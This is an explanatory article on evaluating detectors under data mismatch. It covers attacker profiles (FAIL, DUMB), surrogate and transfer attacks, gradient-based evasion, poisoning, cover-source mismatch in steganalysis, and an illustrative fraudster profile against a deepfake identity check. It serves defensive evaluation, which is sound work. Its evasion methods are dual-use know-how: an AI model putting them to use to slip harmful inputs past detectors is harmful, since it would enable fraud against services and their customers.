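# Evaluating Detectors Against Attackers When Their Data Differ

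## Detectors, attackers and the three data distributions

A detector is a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless ones, as spam filters and malware scanners do. Newer detectors look for deepfakes (synthetic or altered images, video and speech), prompts meant to make a chatbot misbehave, or messages hidden inside ordinary pictures. Most detectors are machine-learning models. A developer collects labelled examples of harmful and harmless inputs, trains a model on some of them, and measures its error rate on the rest. This estimates the error rate on new inputs of the same kind. In use, though, a detector receives inputs from other cameras, other languages and later years, and attackers alter some inputs to evade detection. The attackers work from their own data, which may or may not resemble the developer's.

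Two parties matter in what follows. The defender is whoever builds or runs the detector, and the attacker is whoever wants a harmful or fake input to pass as harmless or genuine. (Papers on hidden messages often swap the names, since there the person hunting for the message is the one "attacking" it.)

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

A detector gives each input a score, which should be high for harmful inputs and low for harmless ones. The defender picks a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either.

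Suppose two fakes have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine images have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector catches one of the two fakes and flags no genuine images. At 0.3, it catches both fakes but also flags one genuine image. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC equals the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one. In the example, the fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a fake and a genuine image, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, though many papers multiply the AUC by 100.

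The AUC covers every threshold at once, so it can compare detectors whose scores use different scales, but it does not show whether the threshold in use is a good one. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested six openly available deepfake detectors, including MAT. On faces from the FairFace dataset, against fakes made with the face-swapping tool SimSwap, MAT reached an AUC of 90.1, but its accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 was 50.3%, no better than chance. The other published scores imply that it labelled almost every face fake, including the real ones, so a service using the default threshold would have turned away nearly every honest customer.

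### Evasion, surrogates and transfer

Evasion means altering an input so that the detector misclassifies it. The alteration, or perturbation, must leave the input fit for its purpose. For example, spam must still advertise something, and a swapped face must still look like the person it imitates. Evaluators therefore set a perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change, such as how many words in an email or how far any pixel's value may shift.

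How well an attacker can use that budget depends on access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) separates white-box attackers, who know the whole system, including its training data and architecture, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and can at most send inputs and read the answers. There are many levels of access in between. A white-box attacker can compute the model's gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error most. Two standard test attacks use this gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, x\* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where x is the input, J the model's error and ε the budget, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many such steps and brings the result back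 within the budget after each one.

Outside attackers rarely have access to the gradients of the defender's detector, the target model. They can instead train a surrogate model, use their full access to it to prepare an attack, and then submit the altered input to the target. If the input is also misclassified by the target, the attack has transferred. Transfer is possible because models trained for the same task tend to learn partly overlapping boundaries between classes, according to several of the papers that NIST reviews.

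Real attackers often use cruder methods than this. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation. A test that uses only FGSM and PGD would not cover these methods.

### One identity check, three bodies of data

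Suppose a company lets people open bank accounts online. A new customer photographs an identity document and then films their own face with a phone. Software compares the two faces, and a deepfake detector checks that the filmed one is real. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes such remote checks as a standard requirement in banking, government benefits and border control. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the American service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

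Evaluating the company's detector involves three data distributions. A distribution is, loosely, how often each kind of input appears. Two datasets share a distribution if both could be random draws from the same source.

The defender's data are the examples that the company or its supplier used to train the detector. Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity-check vendor Sumsub, point to a lack of public datasets of identity checks. A developer without its own recordings is therefore likely to use academic collections such as FaceForensics++. That collection draws on 1,000 YouTube videos, and its fakes come mostly from generators that predate 2019.

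The attacker's data are whatever the fraudster's surrogate learned from, for instance faces scraped from social media and run through a free face-swapping tool.

The deployment data are the submissions that arrive through the app. Most come from honest customers filming themselves in bad light over poor connections, and some come from fraudsters. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) identifies the variety of ways to generate a fake and the degraded quality of the images as difficulties for detectors in this setting. Deployment data differ from a clean training set in both respects.

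A mismatch is a difference between any two of the three distributions, or between the attacker's and the defender's models. Any two of the distributions can match while the third differs. The company and the fraudster may have downloaded the same academic dataset, which resembles none of the company's customers. The company may instead train on its own recorded sessions, which the fraudster has never seen. Or the fraudster may hold stolen session videos that are closer to the real traffic than any data the company's supplier used. All three distributions may also differ from one another, which is probably usual for a service that buys its detector.

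An attack works less well when the attacker's data differ from the defender's, because it is fitted to quirks of the surrogate that the target does not share. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, describe probing the models of large IT companies through their public interfaces. They needed a dataset for their surrogate but did not know what data the companies had used. They then varied dataset source, model architecture and class balance in eight combinations of match and mismatch, and found that mismatches in all three substantially reduced the attacks' success. The defender cannot rely on that protection, since it does not know what the attacker has.

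When the defender's data differ from the deployment data, the mismatch harms both the defender and its honest customers. The published gaps in performance are large. *AuViRe* (2025) reports that its detector of doctored talking-head videos reached an AUC of 99.9 on academic benchmarks but 75.5 on videos from social media. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, compared with their original tests on academic datasets. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 on this scale, so a detector whose near-perfect AUC is halved does no better than guessing. It also matters whether the errors fall on real or fake faces. When Pirogov and Artemev ran their six detectors on genuine photographs alone, most of the detectors frequently gave real faces scores close to those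 of certain fakes.

These figures do not separate the causes, which may be newer generators, heavier compression or different people on camera. The age of the training data is probably part of it. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that detectors from universities and from a US government programme both did poorly on political deepfakes from social media, but the university ones did substantially better. The paper's explanation is that the university detectors had trained on more recent fakes, while the government programme had ended. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) uses the term external validity for whether benchmark performance carries over to the media a deployed detector meets. As of July 2026, the review of the evidence in *VendorBench-100* (2026) found the answer "consistently discouraging".

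The remaining pair, the attacker's data and the deployment data, is the easiest to overlook. A perturbation tuned on clean image files may have to pass through a phone camera, odd lighting and the app's resizing before it reaches the detector, and each of these can weaken it. Some fraudsters bypass the camera by feeding a prepared video into the app. This is called an injection attack, and ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for identity proofing, requires independent tests of whether a service can detect it.

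The same mismatch can mislead whoever runs the test. When Pirogov and Artemev compressed their fakes as JPEG files and compared them with the genuine photographs, MAT's overall AUC against SimSwap fakes rose from 79.7 to 88.1. They suggest that the compression itself had become the signal. At a service where honest customers' pictures are also compressed, that signal and the gain would disappear. Shrinking the fakes to at most 128 pixels lowered the AUC of SBI, the strongest detector in the study, from 95.5 to 38.6, so it now tended to score the fakes as more genuine than the real faces. An evaluator who lets attacked and ordinary inputs differ in file format or size may therefore be measuring mostly that difference.

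### Why held-out tests fail against an opponent

Developers usually estimate how a detector will perform by testing it on labelled data held out of training. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by splitting it into, say, five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set once. Either way, the estimate holds for future inputs only if they follow the same distribution as the data in hand, which is called the stationarity assumption.

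The assumption that new data will resemble old data fails through ordinary change, as phones improve and customers move. Attackers also make it fail deliberately, by looking for the detector's mistakes and shifting the data toward them. Collecting more data of the old kind doesn't solve the problem, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate for the old distribution.

*Evaluation of Classifiers* (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006), from John Baras's group at the University of Maryland, is an early statement of the problem. Cárdenas and Baras observed that computer security had borrowed its test methods from fields without adversaries, and repeated a quip about a standard collection of news articles: "the Reuters-21578 data set never tried to evade your classifier". They argued that an attacker will start by violating the assumptions on which the classifier relies. They advised making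 few assumptions, writing them down, and testing how well they hold up under attack. They would call a system secure only if it meets its target against every attacker in a stated class, which is much harder than performing well on average.

The fullest early framework is that of Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper whose journal version dates from 2014. They describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and then write the inputs of each class (harmful or harmless) as a mixture:

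p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = true) · p(A = true | Y) + p(X | Y, A = false) · p(A = false | Y)

X is the input, Y is its class, and A indicates whether an attacker has manipulated the input. Ordinary testing sets the share of manipulated inputs to zero. The evaluator's job is to set a realistic share, simulate the attack to generate the manipulated inputs, and test again.

In their spam experiment, they trained eight filters on 10,000 emails (two kinds of linear classifier, each with four vocabulary sizes) and tested them on the next 10,000 by date. Without an attack, the eight did about equally well, so a developer with only the usual figures could have picked any of them. They then simulated an attacker who knew each filter completely and could add or disguise a limited number of words in every spam message. All eight filters failed completely once the limit reached between 30 and 50 words, but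 at lower limits one of them, a logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary, performed clearly better than the others.

A second experiment, closer to the identity check, tested a system that combines face and fingerprint scores to decide whom to admit. It was set to accept 90% of genuine users and one impostor in a thousand. An impostor with a perfect copy of the victim's face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. The acceptance rate for genuine users didn't change, so nothing in the ordinary traffic would have warned the operator. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic. The impostor rates are therefore upper-end estimates for this system, but even a much weaker forgery would succeed far more often than one time in a thousand.

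Defenders can collect new attacks as they appear and retrain the detector, which is how many spam filters and malware scanners are kept up to date. With this approach, every new trick works until somebody notices it. Biggio and colleagues call this the reactive arms race and recommend simulating attacks before deployment. This makes the attacker spend more effort on each round, but a simulation can cover only the attacks that the evaluator has thought of.

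Their framework also keeps one part of the stationarity assumption, that unmanipulated inputs follow the distribution of the defender's own data, apart from an optional allowance for drift over time. The deepfake results above suggest that this part fails too, often badly. The attacker in the spam example knew the filter perfectly, but the fraudster with a surrogate does not know the detector perfectly. An evaluation under mismatch has to drop both simplifications by varying and measuring the attacker's knowledge and the ordinary traffic.

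The evaluator first lists what the attacker knows and has, then lists what the defender assumes about its own data and future inputs, and tests those assumptions where possible. The two lists define a grid of matched and mismatched cases. The evaluator measures how often attacks transfer in these cases, adds any defence (usually adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples too), and measures again. Only after these measurements does it make sense to set the alarm threshold, taking into account how rare harmful inputs are in real traffic, and to identify which cases in the grid resemble the actual deployment.

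## Stating what the attacker knows

A detector that stops one attacker may fail against another who has better data or more attempts. The evaluator therefore writes an attacker profile, which security papers usually call a threat model, before anyone prepares an attack. Biggio and colleagues build the profile from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and assume that the attacker acts rationally on all three.

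The attacker's goal covers the kind of harm and how selective the attacker is. Getting harmful inputs accepted is an integrity violation, shutting out legitimate users is an availability violation, and extracting confidential information is a privacy violation. The attacker may want one particular input misclassified or may be content with any. The goal affects how to score the test. A spammer wants as many messages as possible to arrive, so the share that gets through is a fair measure. A fraudster who needs only one account can fail a few times first. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once 41% of the time.

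Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge in terms of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters and any feedback from the detector. Features are the measurements the detector uses, such as how often each word appears in an email. Feedback is whatever the attacker learns by submitting inputs and watching the result, which may be a score, a yes or no, or nothing at all. It deserves its own heading because it can make up for what the attacker doesn't know about the other items. With enough answers from the detector, an attacker can train a surrogate model to reproduce them.

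Capability is what the attacker can change. Some attackers can plant examples in the training data, which is called poisoning, while others can alter only the inputs the detector receives after deployment. The evaluator also records how many inputs the attacker controls, which features the attacker can change, and by how much. Some of these limits depend on the application, and an attacker can't always change one feature without changing another.

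### Why "white box" and "black box" are too coarse

The usual labels, white box and black box, reduce all these items to two categories, and their meanings vary between papers. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, point to one black-box attacker in the literature who knows the complete list of features and another who sees only the raw data. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe a usage in which a black-box attacker has no information about the detector but can query it. The claim that a detector resists black-box attacks therefore doesn't specify whether the attacker could query it.

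Real products often fit neither label. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a commercial malware detector whose architecture is publicly known but whose training data, which come from customers' computers, are private. An outside attacker would know some of its features, such as the system calls a program makes, but not others, such as the program's reputation score. The attacker would therefore know a good deal about the detector but still lack much of what a white-box attack requires.

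Vague labels can also distort comparisons between attacks. *SoK* (Suya and Hong, 2023) sorts black-box attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the classifier interactively, how detailed its feedback is, and how good and plentiful the attacker's own data are. With these assumptions stated, Suya and Hong found that some published attacks had been compared with weaker methods than they should have been. In one comparison of query-based attacks, adding surrogate models to the weaker method overturned the original paper's claim.

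### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues replace the two labels with four dimensions: features, algorithms, instances and leverage (FAIL). Each can vary separately and restricts the attacker in a different way.

The features dimension is the set of features that the attacker knows. A surrogate trained without the remaining features only approximates the detector. For example, an antivirus company might derive some features by running each file in a closed analysis environment that outsiders can't reproduce.

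The algorithms dimension covers the learning method and the model it produces. An attacker may know that the detector is a neural network but not how many layers it has. They must then choose a design for the surrogate and hope the attack transfers.

Instances are the labelled examples the attacker has. These may be the defender's whole training set, part of it, or examples the attacker collected independently. A program that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit may be trained on public databases, which the attacker can also download, whereas a malware detector may be trained on private samples. Where the attacker's examples have gaps, the surrogate may have a weakness that the target does not share, which can mislead the attacker.

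Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can modify. For example, one predictor of software exploits combines Twitter posts with entries in vulnerability databases. The attacker can post any number of tweets but cannot edit the databases. Leverage is separate from feature knowledge, since an attacker can know a feature exactly but be unable to change it, or can indirectly change a feature they don't know.

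Suciu and colleagues tested how much these restrictions matter by running JSMA, a standard evasion attack, on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They simulated eleven attackers, each making 100 attacks, and measured success on both the attacker's surrogate and the target.

| Attacker's restriction | Success on surrogate | Success on target |
|---|---|---|
| None (white box) | 80% | 80% |
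| Features: edges of every image missing, two versions | 67% and 86% | 3% and 7% |
| Algorithm: surrogate has one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Algorithm: surrogate has half as many neurons in some layers | 82% | 20% |
| Instances: 70% of the training set | 93% | 18% |
| Instances: most of the training set plus new images from the same distribution, two versions | 90% and 96% | 18% and 19% |
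| Leverage: can change 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Leverage: can change 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Leverage: can change 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

Six of the ten restricted attackers did better on their own surrogate than the white-box attacker did, but then succeeded on the target at most 20% of the time. Without feedback, they would have had no warning that their attacks would fail. The study used one attack on an easy dataset, so small differences between rows mean little, but a drop from 80% to 20% or less is too large to be chance.

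The results for instances conflict with an earlier study, in which the same attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the earlier study enlarged the attacker's training set, which brought the surrogate closer to the target. Two evaluations of an attacker without the full training set can therefore report success rates as different as 19% and 80%, which is a good reason to state how the attacker got their data.

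A separate experiment tested poisoning attacks on Drebin, an Android malware detector. The attacks succeeded half the time when attackers had full knowledge, 12% of the time when they knew 60% of the features, and 3% of the time when they knew 20%. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping features secret is a promising defence, though it works only while the features stay secret.

The four dimensions are also useful for judging other people's evaluations. For each one, Suciu and colleagues ask whether the paper states the attacker's limits and whether its experiments test them. Carlini and colleagues, for example, state clearly that their evasion attack requires complete knowledge of the model, but they don't say what the attacker must know about the features. A reader can check any paper this way in a few minutes, and the gaps are usually unintended assumptions.

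### The eight DUMB cases

DUMB, the attacker model of Alecci and colleagues, takes its name from the three axes on which they compare surrogate and target.

The first two letters stand for dataset source, meaning where the examples came from and how they were collected. For instance, research groups have built many hate-speech datasets, each with its own procedure, and models trained on one do poorly on others. M is the model architecture, such as ResNet18 or VGG16, two widely used image networks. B is the class balance, or the share of each class in the training data. A defender with few harmful examples may generate synthetic ones or discard some of the harmless ones, and an attacker who starts from the same dataset would not see this rebalancing.

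The table lists the eight cases, and its last column paraphrases the situation that Alecci and colleagues give for each.

| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | The attacker has obtained information about the defender's system, legally or illegally, or both parties use the state of the art. |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | Both use state-of-the-art data and architecture, but the defender has changed the class balance to improve performance. |
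| C3 | Same | Different | Same | Both use standard datasets. Several architectures perform about equally well, or the defender has chosen one to suit its computing resources. |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | Both use standard datasets but different architectures, and the defender's augmentation or preprocessing has changed the balance. |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same | The parties use different datasets for the same task. The balance can still match if the task is naturally balanced, and the architecture if both use the state of the art. |
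| C6 | Different | Same | Different | The datasets differ in balance because of how each party built or augmented them, but both use the same state-of-the-art architecture. |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | The datasets and architectures differ, and only the balance matches. |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | Nothing matches, which is the worst case for the attacker. |

These situations are illustrations without frequencies, so the table can't tell an evaluator which case matters most for a given service.

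C1 also combines two different attackers. One has access to the defender's model and can compute its gradients, while the other has trained a separate model with the same settings. For simplicity, Alecci and colleagues treat C1 as the white-box case. They trained only one model for each combination of settings, so their C1 tests run every attack on the model used to generate it. An attacker who trained a separate model would probably do somewhat worse, because two training runs rarely produce identical models.

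Outside the white-box case, attackers do not know which of the eight cases they are in. They cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the wrong data or the wrong architecture, and without feedback they may not learn that the result was poor. The evaluator knows the case and has to keep that knowledge out of the attack. Someone who tunes the attack's strength on the target, or tries several surrogates and keeps the one that transfers best, gives the attacker feedback that the profile may rule out. Alecci and colleagues avoid the first mistake by tuning each attack on the attacker's own model.

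### Combining the models and filling the gaps

FAIL and DUMB both cover architecture and partly overlap on data. FAIL's instances dimension can describe data from a different source, but in the digit experiments even the attacker's new images came from the defender's distribution. DUMB treats the source as a separate axis and adds class balance. It doesn't specify which features the attacker knows or can change, and it reduces each axis to a match or a mismatch, whereas FAIL can describe an attacker who knows 60% of the features. An evaluator can use FAIL to state how much the attacker knows and controls, and DUMB to state how the attacker's training set compares with the defender's.

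Neither model has a dimension for query access. Suciu and colleagues mention a maximum number of queries, but only as one of the budget constraints they list outside the four dimensions. The profile needs a separate entry for query access, covering the number of attempts, what the detector returns, how long the answer takes, and what resources each attempt requires. Five attempts that return an exact score can help the attacker more than fifty that return only a rejection. The entry should also record whether the attacker can get a private copy of the detector, since this removes the limit on attempts.

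The other missing entry is what the attacker knows about the defence. The attacker may be unaware of it, know roughly how it works, or know every setting. How much this entry matters depends on whether the defence relies on hiding something from the attacker or on limiting what the attacker can do, a distinction made by Suciu and colleagues. Feature squeezing, for example, simplifies the detector's inputs in a way the attacker is not supposed to know. Testing it against an uninformed attacker doesn't show how well it works against one who has found out the method, so the evaluator needs a second profile for the informed attacker and an attack prepared with the defence in place.

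### When full knowledge is implausible

Network intrusion detectors monitor an organisation's traffic for signs of a break-in. Apruzzese and colleagues consider an attacker who already controls a computer inside the network and wants to remain unnoticed. They assess how likely this attacker is to have power over each of five things.

An attacker is unlikely to have access to the training data or the trained model. An organisation that builds its own detector keeps both on restricted machines, and one that buys a detector may never see either itself. An attacker who had taken over the detector would also have more direct ways to reach their goal than small perturbations. Attackers are much more likely to know some of the features, because intrusion detectors tend to measure similar things, such as how long a connection lasts, and an expert can guess many of them.

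Feedback is also hard to get. Every query sends suspicious traffic through the network and may set off another alarm, and the detector's alerts go to an administrator's console that the attacker can't see. Apruzzese and colleagues identify three ways an attacker might still get feedback. If the detector automatically blocks what it flags, the attacker can watch which connections fail. The attacker could also break into the console or its logs, though this is unlikely. Finally, if the organisation uses a commercial product, the attacker could buy a copy to experiment on, at some expense and without knowing how the organisation has configured it.

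The fifth element is the level at which the attacker makes changes. In many papers, the attacker edits the detector's features directly, for instance by increasing the value for a connection's duration. A real attacker would have to make the malware wait longer between messages, which would change other features too. The most realistic attacker in this analysis alters real traffic, knows some of the features, and has neither feedback nor training data. Few of the published attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed assume an attacker like this.

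These judgements rest mainly on reasoning about how organisations run their networks, and they do not apply to every detector. For example, an identity check has to tell each applicant whether they have passed, so attackers get some feedback just by applying.

Apruzzese and colleagues worry that defenders will spend money on unrealistic threats. Biggio and colleagues have the opposite concern, and advise designers to rely on as little secrecy as they realistically can. An evaluator can address both concerns by testing against more than one attacker profile. The white-box test shows roughly how badly the detector could perform if its secrets leaked, and the realistic profile is a better basis for deciding which defences to pay for now.

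### Inferring the attacker from past attacks

Every profile so far rests on assumptions. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, try instead to infer the attacker from attacks that the defender has already seen. They describe an attacker by knowledge K, capability C and objective O, where K is the model that the attacker believes the defender is using. The best attack on an input x is then

α\* = argmax g_O(f_K, x, α), over all α in A_C

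Here α is the change to the input, A_C the set of changes the attacker can make, f_K the model as they believe it to be, and g_O the gain they seek. SHERLOC works backwards from the observed attacks, searching for the values of K, C and O whose predicted attacks best match them.

This is difficult because different attackers can produce the same attack. Suppose a detector adds up two weighted measurements, and an attacker changes the first by twice as much as the second. The attacker may believe the first has twice the weight and find both equally easy to change, or believe the weights are equal but find the second harder to change. (If the attacker minimizes α₁² + 2α₂², where α₁ and α₂ are the two changes, the best attack has the same two-to-one ratio.) The defender sees the same change either way. Choi and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. Whichever two of K, C and O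 the defender already knows, some value of the third makes the observed attack optimal.

Their experiments agree with the proof. On synthetic data, SHERLOC reproduced the attacks on linear models almost perfectly but often recovered little about the attacker. Choi and colleagues score recovery as 1 if it is as good as knowing the truth, 0 if it is no better than the starting guess, and negative if it is worse. The score for capability fell from 1.00 with two input features to 0.07 with sixteen, even though SHERLOC had some extra information about the answer. With slightly more complex polynomial models, SHERLOC could recover capability and objective almost fully, but not knowledge. In one setting, the knowledge score was 0.46 to 0.48 after 100 observed attacks and only 0.49 to 0.50 after 5,000.

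An imperfect guess about the attacker can still help the defender. On a dataset of handwritten digits with a linear model, SHERLOC recovered almost none of the attacker's knowledge, yet a defence built on the inferred attacker achieved 95 to 97% of the gain possible with the true attacker's details. That full gain was only 0.065 in the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

For now this method can't replace an assumed profile. Choi and colleagues tested only simple models and assumed that the defender knows the general form of the attacker's problem and has the original version of each input. A company that receives a deepfake has no such original. There are also no attacks to learn from before launch. Later attacks help correct the profile's capability and objective entries more than its knowledge entries, which remain mostly guesswork.

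### A complete profile for the identity check

The table below describes one plausible attacker of the identity-check service from the previous section, a fraudster working alone from outside the company. The entries are illustrative assumptions, and the last column lists what would make the evaluator revise them.

| Item | Entry | Reason to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Open one account under a stolen identity (a targeted integrity violation) | A gang wants many accounts and does not care whose |
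| Features | Knows that the detector examines the face in the video, but not whether it also uses signals from the phone | The fraudster takes the app apart and finds out what it sends |
| Algorithm | Does not know the architecture, and trains a freely available image network as a surrogate | The supplier publishes its architecture |
| Instances and source | Has faces from social media and fakes from a free face-swapping tool, but no company recordings | Recorded sessions leak, or the supplier trained on a public dataset |
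| Class balance | Trains on equal numbers of real and fake faces, without knowing the defender's balance | The supplier describes its training data |
| Leverage | Injects a finished video and so controls every pixel until the app resizes it, but must keep the likeness to the identity document | The app blocks injection, so the fake has to pass through a camera |
| Feedback | Gets three attempts per stolen identity, each answered within minutes by acceptance or rejection, with no score | The fraudster buys access to the same detector |
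| Defence | Expects some deepfake detector, but does not know whether its training included attacked examples | The supplier advertises the defence |
| Budget | Has a week on one rented graphics processor, and makes only changes that a human reviewer would miss | The fraudster joins an organised group |

An attacker can't tell from a rejection alone which check failed. The company also compares the filmed face with the document, so it may have rejected the fake as a poor likeness even though the deepfake detector didn't flag it. An evaluator who tells the simulated attacker which check failed makes them stronger than the attacker described in the profile.

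The evaluator can now work out the DUMB case, because the company or its supplier can describe the defender's side. If the supplier trained a different architecture on its own recordings, with four genuine faces for every fake, the case is C8. If the supplier instead fine-tuned the same free network as the fraudster, the case is C6, although the fraudster prepares the same attack either way.

It is best to vary the profile one entry at a time, so that the cause of any difference in the results is clear. In one variant, the fraudster buys access to the detector and can score as many inputs as they like. In another, they hold a thousand leaked sessions but still have only three attempts. In the last, they have the model itself, which gives the white-box figure.

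## Stating and testing what the defender assumes

An attacker profile leaves out the defender's assumptions about its own data and future inputs. Cárdenas and Baras advised designers to write such assumptions down. The wording matters because a vague assumption can't be tested. "Our training data are representative," for example, doesn't specify what the data represent or how closely. A testable version is "On phone models absent from the training data, the detector's AUC stays above 0.95," which recordings from a few such phones are enough to check.

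Most detectors depend on at least four assumptions. The table states them for the identity-check service.

| Assumption | What would make it false | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The harmless training data resemble the harmless inputs in use | The company enters a country where people use other phones, or the app starts compressing video more | Train without one source of data and test on it; score recent sessions from verified customers |
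| The known attacks resemble future ones | A new face-swapping tool leaves different traces | Train without one family of attacks and test on it |
| The threshold carries over | Honest customers' scores drift upwards | Keep the threshold fixed and measure the false-positive rate on recent honest sessions |
| The attacker will not react to the defence | Fraudsters notice which fakes fail and change their method | Prepare new attacks against the defended detector |

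The assumptions about harmless data and known attacks come first because the others depend on them. A threshold rarely remains valid after the harmless inputs change, and an attacker who reacts to the defence will produce attacks unlike the known ones.

### Cover-source mismatch and stego-mismatch

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary file such as a photograph, and steganalysis tries to detect it. The untouched photograph, called the cover, belongs to the harmless class, and the version with a message, called the stego image, belongs to the harmful class. If the covers in use differ from those in the training data, the first assumption fails, which researchers call cover-source mismatch. If the hiding method differs, the second assumption fails, which they call stego-mismatch.

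*Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2019) traces cover-source mismatch to differences in sensors, camera settings, processing software, image size and resolution. Stego-mismatch can come from a different hiding algorithm or a different message length. According to Chaumont, researchers had known about cover-source mismatch for ten years by 2018.

Steganalysis is so sensitive to these changes because the signal is tiny. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019), in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, hid messages in 1,000 photographs with a method called HILL, which changed about 9% of the pixels, each by a single brightness level. To detect this, a detector has to learn what the noise in an untouched photograph looks like. Software that removes noise from photographs therefore changes the harmless class a great deal, even if the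 picture looks the same to people.

In *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (2022), Abecidan, Itier and colleagues measured how much damage this can do. They took raw photographs from one camera model, processed them in different ways, and trained a simple linear detector on each version. The two versions below differ only in how strongly the software removed noise.

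| Training images | Error on images without denoising | Error on heavily denoised images |
|---|---|---|
| Without denoising | 5% | 77% |
| Heavily denoised | 48% | 0.18% |

Heavily denoised images are very easy for a detector trained on them, but the detector trained on ordinary images does worse than the 50% error of guessing, so the rule it learned is mostly backwards for the denoised images. These figures are an extreme case because Abecidan and colleagues hid unusually long messages. They did so because many of their detectors learned nothing from messages of a more standard length, even when the training and test data matched.

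They also use a measure called regret, which is helpful well beyond steganalysis. If E(s, t) is the error of a detector trained on source s and tested on source t, the regret is

R(s, t) = E(s, t) − E(t, t)

The second term is the target's intrinsic difficulty, the error that remains even when the training data match. In the table, the regret is 76.8 percentage points in one direction and 43 in the other. Without subtracting the intrinsic difficulty, an evaluator can't tell a mismatched source from a hard one. Suppose a detector has a 30% error rate on a new source. Better-matched training data would help a lot if a detector trained on that source has a 5% error rate, but hardly at all if its error rate is 28%.

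Photographs from Flickr provided a more realistic test. Abecidan and colleagues trained a neural network on ALASKA, an academic collection of images from 479 cameras, and found a regret of 19 points on Flickr images. The intrinsic difficulty was 24%, so the total error was about 43%, not far from guessing. A network trained on 860,000 ImageNet images, over ten times as many but also poorly matched to Flickr, did no better, with a regret of 20 points.

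### Remedies, and ways to notice mismatch without labels

Chaumont describes three approaches to mismatch. A defender can train one detector on data as varied as possible, train many specialised detectors and choose among them, or adapt a detector to the unlabelled images it has to judge. If the detector is fixed before deployment, the attacker can change method afterwards, but an examiner who already holds the suspect images can adapt the detector to them when the attacker can no longer respond. The identity-check service has to decide within minutes, but it could re-examine last month's accounts in this way.

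For the first approach, Abecidan and colleagues looked for a small but varied training set. They combined three settings for each of five processing steps into 243 pipelines and computed the regret between every pair. They then searched for a few pipelines such that each of the 243 had low regret with at least one of them. Five were enough to keep this regret within 10 points, but keeping it within 2 points required 26. Denoising, shrinking and sharpening after resizing caused most of the differences, so a defender who can vary only a few things should probably start with these.

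The selected pipelines worked less predictably on Flickr. The set chosen for a limit of 8 points cut the regret to 10, about half that of the much larger collections, with 11,000 training images. The set chosen for a limit of 6 points had a regret of 18, the same as pipelines picked at random. A defender without labelled Flickr images would not have known which set to use.

A year later, the same group tried adapting to the target. In *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2023) assume that the defender has a batch of unlabelled images, all processed in the same way, and wants to find the best training source for them. They describe each set of images by the main directions in which its features vary, and measure the angles θᵢ between the directions of the two sets. The distance between a source and the target is

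NSCD = (sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θₘ) / m

where m is the number of angles. It is 0 if the two sets vary in the same directions and 1 if the directions are at right angles. It also barely changes with the share of stego images in the batch, which the defender doesn't know.

Choosing the source with the smallest distance left a regret above 5 points for at most 2% of the targets. Comparing only the average features of the two sets, an older and simpler method, did so for 14 to 20%. The new method works reasonably well with 100 target images but not with ten, where 24 to 45% of the targets had a regret above 5 points. Abecidan and colleagues tested it with linear detectors on images that came from the same 1,000 pipelines as the possible sources, so its value for photographs from the open web is unknown. The identity-check company would also have to sort its sessions by phone model and app version first,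 since these don't all process video in the same way.

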